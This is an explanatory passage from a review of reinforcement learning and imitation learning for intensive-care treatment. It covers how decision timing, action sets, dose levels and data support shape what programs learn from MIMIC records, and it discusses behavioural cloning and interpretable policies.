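Shorter steps also cause a problem, as the ten-minute version of the diabetes data showed. If a nurse sets an infusion and leaves it for two hours, ten-minute steps turn this into twelve decisions. The program is then trained as if it could change the dose every ten minutes. When it can't, a dose that it would soon have changed stays in place for much longer. In the simulator, programs trained on ten-minute steps did better than those trained on two-hour bins but worse than those trained on the real times.

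### Keeping the real times

The alternative that Frost and colleagues favour is to leave decisions where they occurred and tell the program how long each one lasted. The mathematical frame for this is the semi-Markov decision process, in which an action leads to a next state and a waiting time together:

*T*(*s*ₖ₊₁, Δ*t*ₖ | *s*ₖ, *a*ₖ)

Here *k* counts decisions and Δ*t*ₖ is the time from decision *k* to the next one. Discounting then follows the clock instead of the number of decisions:

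*J*(*π*) = E[ Σₖ *γ*^(*t*ₖ) *R*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ, *s*ₖ₊₁, Δ*t*ₖ) ]

where *t*ₖ is the time of decision *k*, and *R* adds up the rewards collected while the patient waits for the next decision. With *γ* = 0.999 per minute, a reward 20 minutes away keeps 98% of its value and one four hours away keeps 79%. An ordinary process with *γ* = 0.95 per step would take 5% off in both cases, if each wait counted as one step.

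A semi-Markov program needs records with real decision times. These are scarce because the standard sepsis datasets group data into time bins. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026), released in June, provides real decision times for insulin, with 376,310 decisions for 12,209 patients from MIMIC-IV. The state is a list of up to 400 events from the past seven days, rather than an average. Each event includes its value and the number of minutes since it happened, so the program can distinguish old results from new ones and nobody has to fill in missing values.

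The hardest part was deciding what counts as a decision, because the records do not show when a nurse considered a change and chose against it. Frost and Harris place a decision at every glucose measurement. They record whether staff kept the insulin rate, changed it or stopped the infusion, starting 5 minutes before the measurement and ending 30 minutes after it or 5 minutes before the next measurement, whichever comes first. For the patient in the example, the window for the 10:20 reading runs from 10:15 to 10:50. The change at 10:40 falls inside it, so the record correctly pairs a glucose of 13.0 with an increase of 2 units per hour.

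Under this rule, if the nurse had been busy and made the change at 10:55, the dataset would list the 10:20 reading as a decision to keep the rate. Frost and Harris also remove changes of more than 5.5 units per hour as outliers, which keeps a program within safer limits but removes the most drastic responses from the data. The patients still come from a single hospital, and the same hidden reasons for treatment remain.

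In their first experiments, Frost and Harris trained the same programs on the same decisions, once with ordinary discounting and once with semi-Markov discounting. The resulting policies had different estimated returns, and the highest came from a semi-Markov version. These results show that how time is handled affects what a program learns, but because the returns are estimated from records, they cannot show which policy would be better for patients.

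Sepsis will be harder to handle this way. A glucose check is a natural starting point for an insulin decision, but no single measurement prompts a doctor to give fluid or start norepinephrine, and monitors display blood pressure continuously. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MIMIC-III to build a continuous-time simulator of sepsis, which removes the need to find decision points. A program can treat the simulated patient for any length of time, and the reward accumulates throughout the treatment. This makes the timing realistic, but the patient's response depends on a model built from the same observational records.

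## Which treatments become the program's actions, and what does each choice leave out?

A program can recommend only the treatments that researchers put on its list of actions. A doctor in intensive care chooses among dozens of drugs, several kinds of fluid and a ventilator with half a dozen settings, and most of these can be given or set at any level within a range. Researchers shorten the list because many learning methods need a fixed set of options, and because the program can learn about an option only from recorded patients who received it. The treatments they leave out still affected those patients, and the program may attribute their effects to the treatments on the list.

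### From two actions to thousands

The shortest lists contain a single yes-or-no choice. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) used hourly MIMIC-III records to train programs to imitate the decision to put a patient on a ventilator. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) used one-day steps and two lists. One list offers ventilator support or "no treatment". The other adds antibiotics, which gives four actions: neither, antibiotics alone, ventilator alone, or both. OVISS, a study of vasopressin in septic shock, also used a yes-or-no choice, which was whether to start the drug.

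Most sepsis research uses a grid of fluids and vasopressors. The AI Clinician sorts each into five levels, which gives 25 combinations. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt it from its published code. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) presents VentAI, a program that chooses three settings for patients already on a ventilator: the tidal volume (the air in each breath, per kilogram of ideal body weight), the positive end-expiratory pressure or PEEP (the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths), and the fraction of oxygen in the air. Each has seven ranges, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 actions. DeepVent, described in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022), uses the same three settings, also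 with seven ranges each. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes six settings, and the ranges that clinicians drew up for them allow 26,880 combinations.

| Action set | Actions | Used by | Not represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator on or off | 2 | Jarrett and colleagues; Bica and colleagues | ventilator mode and settings, all drugs |
| Start vasopressin or not | 2 | OVISS | dose, all other treatments |
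| Ventilator on or off, with or without antibiotics | 4 | Jarrett and colleagues | which antibiotic, ventilator settings, fluids, vasopressors |
| Fluids and vasopressors, three levels each | 9 | a coarser form of the 25-action grid | as for the 25-action grid, with less detail on dose |
| Fluids and vasopressors, five levels each | 25 | AI Clinician; Ji and colleagues | which vasopressor, which fluid, fluid removal, antibiotics, ventilation |
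| Three ventilator settings, seven ranges each | 343 | Peine and colleagues; Kondrup and colleagues | mode, breathing rate, starting or stopping ventilation |
| Six ventilator settings | 26,880 | Yousuf and colleagues | starting or stopping ventilation, all drugs |

Even among sepsis studies, the grid of fluid and vasopressor doses varies. *The Health Gym* uses four levels of each treatment (16 actions), *POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020) uses four levels of fluid and five of vasopressor (20 actions), and *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) uses five levels of fluid and six of vasopressor (30 actions). "A high dose" may therefore be a different amount in each policy.

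### What "ventilated" leaves out

An invented patient spends days 3 to 8 of a ten-day stay on a ventilator. If each day is labeled by whether the ventilator is on or off, her record has two "off" labels, then six "on" and two more "off". Her doctors made two major decisions, to intubate her (put a tube into her windpipe) on day 3 and to extubate her (take it out) on day 9. The other labels record no change. "On" therefore means "intubate" on day 3 and "continue" on the next five days, and the program has the same output for both. A recommendation of "off" on day 6 would mean extubating her, but most of the program's training examples of "off" come from patients who had no tube to remove. The program also cannot recommend the usual preparation for extubation, in which staff reduce sedation and let the patient try to breathe with little help.

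"Off" also groups together patients who have recovered, patients who never needed a ventilator, patients who refused one, and patients whose families and doctors agreed to remove the tube and let them die.

The label also leaves out how the ventilator is treating the patient. According to *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, the ventilator's mode determines which quantities staff control, which the patient controls and which staff only monitor. In volume control, staff set the tidal volume. In pressure control, they set the pressure, and the volume then depends on how stiff the lungs are. Staff choose PEEP and oxygen in every mode. Too little PEEP lets parts of the lung collapse, and too much can reduce the heart's output. Too little oxygen starves the organs, and too much is toxic to the lungs.

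An on/off action for ventilation does not distinguish a patient who receives a tidal volume of 6 mL per kilogram from one who receives 12, although the larger breaths can injure the lungs. Peine and colleagues cite solid evidence for limiting the volume to 6 mL per kilogram. If ventilated patients do badly in the records, a program with only the on/off action cannot separate the effect of the breathing tube from the effect of poor settings.

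The 343-action lists include three of these settings but omit the original yes-or-no choice. DeepVent's trajectories start when the patient is intubated and run for 72 hours, and VentAI uses only periods of volume-controlled ventilation. Neither program can recommend extubation or a change of mode. Yousuf and colleagues add the mode, the breathing rate and the driving pressure, but still include no action for extubation.

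### What "on antibiotics" leaves out

An action labelled only "antibiotics" omits the drug, its indication (the reason for giving it) and its spectrum (the range of bacteria it kills). The same label covers a patient who receives cefazolin for a day to prevent infection after a hip operation and one who receives meropenem and vancomycin for septic shock. Meropenem has a very broad spectrum, and hospitals try to reserve it because heavy use encourages resistant bacteria. A program that can only recommend "antibiotics" can't advise whether a particular patient needs meropenem.

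The actions also leave out the antibiotic dose. The kidneys clear many antibiotics from the blood, and sepsis often damages them, so doctors have to adjust doses to avoid both poisoning and undertreatment.

Much of the skill in using antibiotics is in changing them. On day 3 the laboratory may identify the bacterium, and the doctor may replace meropenem with a narrower drug. The label is "on" before and after the switch, so the program's data don't record this decision. If the laboratory instead reports that the bacterium resists the first drug, the patient has gone two days without effective treatment, but those days are also labeled "on". If the patient dies, a program that compares outcomes would count the death against antibiotics in general.

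The stopping date appears only indirectly, as the first day labelled "off". The program never chooses the length of a course, and the label does not show whether the drug was stopped because the course was complete, because doctors ruled out an infection, or because of a decision to stop all treatment. One-day steps also leave out how quickly a patient in shock received the first dose.

The "no treatment" label needs the most caution. Jarrett and colleagues selected 5,833 patients who had received antibiotics, ventilation or both. In their two-action version, a patient who had only antibiotics counts as untreated throughout. In both versions, a patient on norepinephrine and dialysis also counts as untreated while breathing without a machine and taking no antibiotics. Such labels may be adequate for comparing imitation methods, but it would be wrong to read the results as advice on whether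 to treat.

### Decisions that no list contains

Fluids and vasopressors support a patient while another treatment, such as an antibiotic, an operation, or a drain in an abscess, deals with the cause of the illness. Ji and colleagues give an example from their replication of the AI Clinician. A man had collapsed with pneumonia behind a large lung tumour, and doctors put in a chest tube that drained more than a litre of fluid. Neither the tube nor any treatment for the cancer was among the program's 25 actions. The team used the learned model to simulate his stay under the program's recommendations, and he survived in all five simulations. In reality he died, and the team found it very unlikely that different doses of fluid and vasopressor would have saved him.

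Another of their patients was recovering from heart surgery, and her doctors were giving diuretics, which make the kidneys remove fluid. The grid has no action for diuretics, so removing fluid and giving none count as the same action. For patients in her state, clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how doctors use AI advice in sepsis, lists fluids, vasopressors and diuretics as the three main treatments.

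Withdrawal of treatment, by contrast, is missing because researchers try to delete it from the data. The AI Clinician's code removes patients who died within 24 hours of the end of the recorded window, had received a vasopressor, and were no longer on it when the window ended. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), which uses the same grid variables in hourly steps, also excludes admissions in which doctors withdrew treatment. These rules miss decisions made later. The man with the tumour stayed in the data because he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care 12 days after his trajectory ended. The rules also leave the program with nothing useful to offer while a family is weighing that choice, since survival is its only aim. It can recommend giving no fluid and no vasopressor, but that is also the right action for someone who has recovered.

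### How a dose becomes a level

The usual method for the 25-action grid, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes it, starts from the total fluid and highest vasopressor dose in each window. Level 0 means that the patient received none. Researchers then sort all the non-zero doses of each treatment and cut them into four groups of equal size. Suppose that the records contained only eight non-zero vasopressor doses, in micrograms per kilogram per minute:

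| Level | Doses |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.03, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08, 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.45, 1.50 |

Setting the cut points at quantiles of the non-zero doses gives every non-zero level the same number of cases, which helps the program learn. But the cut points then depend on the doses the hospital usually gives, not on their effects. In a hospital that uses more norepinephrine, level 3 would be a higher dose.

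Before sorting doses, researchers convert the different vasopressors to a common scale. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) counts phenylephrine as a tenth of the same dose of norepinephrine and dopamine as a hundredth, and multiplies the vasopressin dose in units per minute by 2.5. A patient on 0.1 of norepinephrine who also receives 0.04 units of vasopressin per minute therefore scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, the same as a patient on 0.2 of norepinephrine alone. This combined score leaves out the decision studied in OVISS, whether to add vasopressin. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* similarly adds together salt solutions, protein-based fluids and blood products after adjusting for their concentration, so a transfusion for bleeding and a litre of saline for low blood pressure are measured on the same scale.

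Taking the highest dose in the window causes another distortion, because five minutes on a high dose count as much as four hours. Ji and colleagues suspect this is why the last action included a vasopressor in 4.9% of training trajectories that ended with a surviving patient's discharge, although doctors wean patients off these drugs before they leave intensive care. Among stays with the same ending that the learned model simulated under the program's policy, the figure was 52.8%.

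### What the top level hides

The highest dose level usually has no upper limit. In the example above, level 4 includes one patient who received 0.45 and another who received 1.50, more than three times as much, and the patients at this level are in the deepest shock. If the program recommends level 4, someone still has to turn that into a dose. The midpoint of the two doses, about 0.98, is more than twice what the first patient received and well below what the second did.

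VentAI's published ranges show the same problem with oxygen. They rise in steps of five percentage points from 25% to 55%, and a single level covers everything above 55%, up to the 100% a ventilator can deliver. Compared with clinicians, VentAI chose the top level 59.8% less often and the level from 50% to 55% about 140% more often. Peine and colleagues present this as avoiding high oxygen. But counts of levels cannot show whether the program was recommending small adjustments, such as from 60% to 55%, or drops from 100% to 55%, which could kill a patient.

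Cutoffs in the middle of the scale also matter. VentAI recommends tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL per kilogram about three times as often as clinicians do, but this range contains the 6 mL limit, so a recommendation within it can be protective or too high.

Futoma and colleagues used fixed cut points instead of quartiles and gave the top level an upper limit. Their highest vasopressor level runs from 40 to 150 micrograms per kilogram per hour. Doses within that level can still differ nearly fourfold, but the stated limits let readers see how large the difference can be.

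### Counting the patients behind each choice

Longer lists describe treatment better but leave fewer cases for each action. The term for the number of recorded cases of an action in a given kind of state is support. Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, set out the AI Clinician's design, which groups patients into 750 states and allows 25 actions in each. The program has to judge

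750 × 25 = 18,750

pairs of state and action. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from 17,083 patients, so there are more pairs than patients. Each patient contributes at most 20 steps, or 341,660 in all, which would be about 18 per pair if doctors spread their choices evenly. Adding ventilation and antibiotics as yes-or-no choices multiplies the list by four:

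750 × 25 × 2 × 2 = 75,000

The patients are the same, so the average falls to fewer than five steps per pair.

Doctors do not spread their choices evenly. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time. At that rate, the 15,000 pairs that include a vasopressor share about 51,000 steps, an average of 3.4 each. Adding ventilation and antibiotics raises the number of such pairs to 60,000, leaving less than one step per pair on average. These estimates are generous because many stays are shorter than 20 steps and several steps in a pair may come from one patient.

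The heart surgery patient's state occurred 632 times in the training data. Clinicians chose the most common action 161 times, and the patient survived in 148 of these cases (92%). They chose the program's recommended action six times, and all six patients survived, so it looked better. But if the true survival rate were 92% for both actions, six survivors out of six would occur about 60% of the time. The AI Clinician excludes actions with fewer than five cases in a state, so six cases were just enough to keep this one. Ji and colleagues found that in the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, clinicians chose it an average of 6.4 times, compared with 154.5 times for the most common action.

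Researchers can raise the count for each state-action pair by using fewer states. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* uses 200 states and 30 actions, for only 6,000 pairs. But each state then groups patients who differ more, including in ways that influenced their treatment.

Yousuf and colleagues instead limit the program to actions that occur in the data. Of the 26,880 possible combinations of ventilator settings, clinicians used 1,870, or about 7%. The team argues that this limit removes dangerous combinations, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen, because clinicians avoid them. The precaution is sensible but only a weak guarantee of safety, because a combination stays available if any patient received it, even if nobody with similar lungs ever did. Some of the excluded combinations may also be merely unusual rather than dangerous.

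### Valuing each treatment separately

There is a way to enlarge the list without needing cases of every combination. Reinforcement learning programs commonly choose between actions by their Q-values. The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated total future reward of taking action *a* in state *s*. The ordinary approach treats "medium fluid with low vasopressor" and "medium fluid with no vasopressor" as unrelated, so experience with one teaches the program nothing about the other. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, split the action into its *D* component treatments and add up a value for each:

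*Q*(*s*, **a**) = Σ_d *q*_d(*s*, *a*_d)

For the sepsis grid this is

*Q*(*s*, fluid, vasopressor) = *q*_fluid(*s*, fluid) + *q*_vaso(*s*, vasopressor)

Each part can depend on the whole state but on only one treatment. Data from all patients who received a medium amount of fluid can now be used to estimate the value of that amount, regardless of the vasopressor they received.

If *n*_d is the number of levels of treatment *d*, the ordinary approach estimates the product of all the *n*_d values for each state. The additive form needs their sum, minus *D*, plus 1. (The subtraction arises because adding 10 to every fluid value and taking 10 from every vasopressor value changes no total.) With 750 states, the numbers to estimate are:

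| Action set | Every combination separately | Additive form |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator and antibiotics, on or off | 3,000 | 2,250 |
| Fluids and vasopressors, three levels each | 6,750 | 3,750 |
| Fluids and vasopressors, five levels each | 18,750 | 6,750 |
| The same, with ventilator and antibiotics | 75,000 | 8,250 |
| Three ventilator settings, seven ranges each | 257,250 | 14,250 |

Adding ventilation and antibiotics to the sepsis grid now costs 1,500 extra numbers instead of 56,250.

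The additive form assumes that treatments don't alter each other's effects. Suppose that in some state the true value is 50 with no treatment, 60 with drug A and 58 with drug B, but 45 with both, because together they damage the kidneys. If doctors know this and never combine them, the records contain only the first three cases. The additive form fits these perfectly and predicts 50 + 10 + 8 = 68 for the combination, so the program recommends it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this danger and advise adding explicit terms for known interactions or going back to treating each combination as a separate action. They also advise limiting the program to combinations that clinicians used reasonably often.

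Additive values can still lead to the best choice when treatments interact. For example, if two treatments each help and help even more together, the additive values are wrong but still rank the combination highest. The values are exactly right if the patient's condition divides into parts that each respond to only one treatment, the rewards add up over the parts, and the policy chooses each treatment by looking only at the part it affects. They can also be exactly right when not all of these conditions hold.

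Tang and colleagues argue that the effects of fluids and vasopressors are close enough to independent, since fluids return more blood to the heart while norepinephrine narrows the vessels and stimulates the heart muscle. This may not hold, because treatments that work by different mechanisms can still be substitutes. If a litre of fluid alone would raise blood pressure to 65 mmHg, norepinephrine adds risk and little benefit.

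The team tested the method in a sepsis simulator with three yes-or-no treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation). Antibiotics and vasopressors both affected blood pressure, which broke the conditions. When the simulated clinicians chose at random, the additive program did better than the ordinary one with fewer than 5,000 simulated patients. With many more patients, the ordinary program did better, because more data reduces random error but not the error from ignoring interactions. The additive program's advantage was clearest when the data rarely or never contained the best action.

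On MIMIC-III, with the 25-action grid, the additive policy had an estimated value of 91.6 and the clinicians 90.3, on a scale where 100 means every patient survives for 48 hours. The first figure had a standard error of 2.1, so the difference is not evidence of a benefit to patients. A more informative difference is that the ordinary program almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid in four hours, while the additive one did so more often, as clinicians do. The team thinks the ordinary program could not learn what large volumes do because the patients who received them were few and unlike one another.

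### Keeping the dose as a number

A program can also recommend the dose itself rather than a dose level. In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the program chooses a volume of fluid every two hours and a dose for each of three groups of drugs. The first group is norepinephrine and phenylephrine, the second is vasopressin and angiotensin II, and the third is epinephrine, dopamine and dobutamine. This avoids a top level with no upper limit, and it keeps the decision to add vasopressin separate from the choice of norepinephrine dose.

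Continuous doses also avoid an error that Yousuf and colleagues found when they converted levels back into ventilator settings. For example, most recorded patients in the range from 5 to 7.5 mL per kilogram might have been at 7 or above. The program learns how those patients fared, but if software converts the recommendation to the midpoint, 6.25, the patient receives a volume for which the program has hardly any data. When six settings are converted at once, the resulting combination can be far from any in the records. In their experiments, this conversion could lead the policy to settings where its predictions were highly uncertain.

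A network that accepts any dose will produce Q-values even for doses nobody received, but it extrapolates these from the doses in the data. A purely continuous output also blurs the distinction between no treatment and a small dose. Starting norepinephrine is a bigger decision for a doctor than slightly increasing a small dose, and about 85% of hours in the data of Futoma and colleagues had no treatment at all. Continuous outputs also cannot represent choices that are not quantities, such as the ventilator mode. The hybrid design of Yousuf and colleagues handles this by treating the mode as a category and the other settings as numbers. The same idea would suit vasopressors, with a yes-or-no action for starting the drug and a number for the dose.

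### Choosing an action set

A good action set starts from a decision that a doctor makes at a recognisable moment. For antibiotics, clinicians would need the actions to cover the choice of drug, or at least of its spectrum, a dose adjusted for kidney function, and whether to narrow, change or stop treatment when test results arrive. For ventilation, they would need separate actions for intubating, adjusting the settings, testing whether the patient can breathe alone, and extubating. For shock, they would need actions for choosing a vasopressor and removing fluid.

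A database of 17,000 patients is too small to support a single list of actions covering all of these treatments. Narrowing the question seems better than making the actions vaguer. "Should this patient, already on norepinephrine, start vasopressin now?" has two possible answers, so 750 states give only 1,500 state-action pairs. A doctor can also tell exactly what the program is recommending, which is hardly possible with an action such as "on antibiotics". The narrow question still leaves out other treatments, so researchers should include those in the state, where they can at least affect the program's recommendations.

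Researchers need to count the patients, not the time steps, for each action in each kind of state, and have the program give no recommendation where there are too few. If they group doses or settings into levels, the cutoffs should follow clinical thresholds such as 6 mL per kilogram, and they should publish the range and typical dose within each level, especially the highest. The additive form is reasonable for treatments that clinicians already combine freely. For other treatments, a pharmacist's list of interactions is a better guide than the data, because doctors avoid harmful combinations and the records therefore contain few examples of them.

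Withdrawal of treatment should be in the data but not among the program's actions. If researchers record when and why treatment was withdrawn, they can end the trajectory there instead of guessing from a falling dose that it was withdrawn. If withdrawal were an action, a program that maximises survival would always advise against it. A program that copies clinicians would recommend it for patients who resemble those who chose it, although the choice depends on what the patient wants, which the state does not include.

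## How does a program learn to copy clinicians?

The simplest way to copy clinicians is behavioural cloning, which predicts the recorded action from the state. Most other imitation methods build on this idea, for example by keeping the program near familiar states or making its rules readable.

### Behavioural cloning

A cloning program calculates a score *f*(*s*, *a*) for each action and turns the scores into probabilities:

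*π*(*a* | *s*) = e^*f*(*s*, *a*) / Σ_b e^*f*(*s*, *b*)

Training then makes the recorded actions more probable by reducing a number called the loss. The usual loss is the average, over all *N* recorded steps, of the negative logarithm of the recorded action's probability:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *π*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)

The loss would be zero if the program gave every recorded action a probability of 1, and it becomes very large if the program gives a recorded action a probability near 0.

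At step 1, a doctor started norepinephrine for the invented patient from the first section. We assume here that the only alternative was fluid alone. An untrained program scores both actions 0, so each has a probability of 0.5 and the loss for this step is −log 0.5 = 0.69. The slope of the loss is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for norepinephrine's score and 0.5 for the score of fluid alone. With a step size of 0.2, training moves the scores against these slopes, to 0.1 and −0.1. Norepinephrine now has a probability of e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + e^−0.1) = 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.60. In a neural network, the same calculation continues back to the internal weights, so the predictions for similar patients change too.

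In that example, clinicians started norepinephrine in 120 of the 200 similar steps. Training on those 120 steps raises the program's predicted probability of starting the drug, while training on the other 80 lowers it. The two effects balance at a probability of 0.6, where the average loss is 0.67. No program given only this state can achieve a lower average loss on these steps, so a high loss may reflect real differences between clinicians rather than poor training.

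Exact doses are hard to predict. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, trained a cloning network on hourly records of 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU to predict fluid and vasopressor doses up to six hours ahead. The predictions correlated only weakly with the real doses, especially several hours ahead, and fluids were less predictable than vasopressors. The team suggests this is because vasopressor doses are so often zero, or because fluid volumes depend more on the individual clinician. The predicted volumes also covered a narrower range than the real ones. A program that minimises squared error would narrow the range like this wherever doctors disagree. If half of them give nothing and half give a litre, its best prediction is 500 mL.

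### How small errors add up

Cloning treats each recorded step separately, but if the program treated a patient, its choices would affect which states came next. Suppose it withholds norepinephrine once when a doctor would have started it, and the patient's blood pressure falls to 45 mmHg and stays there. This state is rare in the records because staff normally act sooner. The program therefore has few examples to learn from, and its next choice is more likely to be wrong too.

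Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let *ε* be the probability that the program departs from the expert's choice in a state that the expert reached, and let each of *T* steps cost between 0 and 1. The expected total cost *C* then satisfies

*C*(program) ≤ *C*(expert) + *εT*²

With *ε* = 0.02 and *T* = 20, if mistakes had no effect on later states, the program would make 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 of them on average. In the worst case, one mistake spoils every later step. The chance of making any mistake is at most 0.4, and the total cost is at most 20, so the extra cost can reach 0.4 × 20 = 8, or 0.02 × 20².

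The bound of 8 is a ceiling, and Ross and colleagues also give a formula for an example in which the damage is smaller but still compounds. A program predicts a sequence in which each item depends on the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous answer. After one mistake, it stays wrong until a second mistake happens to put it right. The expected number of wrong answers is

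*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2*ε*)^(*T*+1)) / (4*ε*) + 1/2

which is 3.3 for the same values of *ε* and *T*, or about eight times the 0.4 expected without compounding.

The usual remedy is to ask the expert again. In DAgger, proposed by Ross and colleagues, the partly trained program acts, the expert labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken, and the program trains on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the examples include states that the program reached through its own mistakes. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little added error, the program's total error then grows in proportion to the number of decisions, *T*, instead of *T*².

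This isn't possible with hospital records, because they contain only states that followed clinicians' treatment. Doctors could label simulated cases instead, but the simulator would have to be built from the same records and would be least reliable in the unfamiliar states that matter here.

Later theory found that how fast error grows with *T* depends on the expert and the program. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid growth with *T*², even if it can question the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that the error from cloning with the logarithmic loss above grows only in proportion to *T* if the expert always makes the same choice in the same state and the program uses one rule for all time steps. The two results are compatible because the older one allows a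 different rule at each step. But Foster and colleagues also found that when the expert's choices vary, growth with *T*² can still be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. Intensive care records belong to this harder case because they pool the choices of many doctors. The analysis also assumes that the program can represent the expert's rule, which fails when doctors act on information missing from the state.

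Nobody has measured compounding error in intensive care, because the MIMIC studies test each prediction in a state that clinicians' treatment produced. The danger is greatest for a program that acts alone. If a doctor reviews each recommendation and corrects the bad ones, the doctor still helps to produce the next state.

### Learning which states are familiar

*Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* was an early attempt to reduce this drift using records alone. It exploits a freedom in the cloning scores, which is that adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 5 and 4. Jarrett and colleagues use the overall level of the scores to represent how typical a state is. They define its energy as

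*E*(*s*) = −log Σ_a e^*f*(*s*, *a*)

which is −2.3 for the first pair of scores and −5.3 for the second. Low energy means that the state resembles those in the records. During training, the method generates artificial states from the current model, then lowers the energy of recorded states and raises that of the artificial ones. It adds this to the ordinary cloning loss, so the same network has to represent both which states clinicians' patients were in and what the clinicians did.

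The table shows how often each method chose the recorded action on MIMIC-III, with one-day steps. The team trained on 4,666 patients, tested on the other 1,167, and repeated this with ten different splits.

| Method | Ventilator on or off | Ventilator and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.498 | 0.251 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.861 | 0.696 |
| Offline inverse reinforcement learning | 0.865 | 0.682 |
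| Energy-based distribution matching | 0.891 | 0.720 |

The new method beat cloning by two to three percentage points. This gain does not show that the method reduces compounding error, because every test state resulted from clinicians' treatment. Control tasks provide better evidence because the trained program could act in them. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the new method reached 90% of the expert's performance after learning from three recorded runs, while cloning reached 61%. With 15 runs, both reached nearly 100%. The method therefore helps most when examples are scarce, which may explain why it improved so little on cloning with data from thousands of patients.

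The energy also describes only the states in the records, not the states that the program's own choices would produce. Jarrett and colleagues accept this as a limitation of working offline.

### Inferring the goals behind the choices

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what clinicians seem to have been trying to achieve. It guesses a reward, works out the best policy for it, compares that policy's behaviour with the clinicians', and adjusts the reward until the two are similar. This is useful because a goal may carry over to situations where the recorded choices do not. For example, a doctor who raises norepinephrine at a blood pressure of 58 mmHg is probably aiming for 65, and that aim also applies at 45.

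More than one reward always fits the records. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any record. Researchers therefore have to restrict the rewards they consider. Finding the best policy for each guessed reward also requires knowing how patients would have responded to other treatments, which the program has to estimate from the same records. This may explain why the offline version in the table above did no better than cloning overall.

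Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, applied the idea to 14,012 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with one-hour steps and the 25-action grid of fluids and vasopressors. They restricted the reward to a weighted sum of changes in a few measurements:

*R* = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ tanh(*S*ᵢ)

Each *S*ᵢ is the change from one hour to the next in a measure such as the SOFA score, blood pressure or lactate. The function tanh keeps each term between −1 and 1, so an improvement of two SOFA points counts as 0.96 and an improvement of four points counts as only slightly more. The program infers the weights *W*ᵢ while it learns a policy.

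As well as using clinicians' behaviour, Yu and Huang used a separate tree model to find the two measurements that best predicted death, the oxygen pressure in the blood and the time blood takes to clot. They added these to the reward, which therefore mixes what clinicians appeared to want with what predicts survival. This may help in finding a better policy, which was their purpose, but it means the weights do not cleanly describe doctors' goals. The reward also includes SOFA terms, so it can penalise starting a vasopressor, because the drug itself can raise the SOFA score.

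### Rules that a doctor can read

A cloning network may predict clinicians' decisions well without showing a doctor how it reaches its predictions. Interpretable policies are meant to solve this. INTERPOLE summarises a patient's history as a set of beliefs about their condition and draws boundaries between the beliefs that lead to different decisions. POETREE uses a decision tree that passes a summary of earlier steps to the next. Both give up some accuracy to be easier to read.

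Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, tried to avoid this sacrifice by using a simple rule that changes with the patient's history. A neural network *g* reads everything up to the previous step and produces a set of weights, which a logistic regression then applies to today's measurements *x*ₜ:

*θ*ₜ = *g*(*x*₁, *a*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)

*P*(treat at time *t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*ₜ·*x*ₜ))

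A doctor can read the weights and see, for instance, how much a raised white cell count adds to the case for giving this patient antibiotics today. The network that produces the weights is still opaque, so the doctor can't see why they differ from yesterday's.

The team tested Contextualized Policy Recovery on 4,195 MIMIC-III patients, using seven measurements over at most six time steps to predict whether they would receive antibiotics. The score was AUROC, the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen treated case above a randomly chosen untreated one, so guessing gives 0.5. Contextualized Policy Recovery scored 0.82, close to the 0.84 of the best opaque network. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.57, INTERPOLE 0.65 and POETREE 0.68. The INTERPOLE and POETREE scores come from earlier work that also used haemoglobin as an input, so the comparison is not exact.

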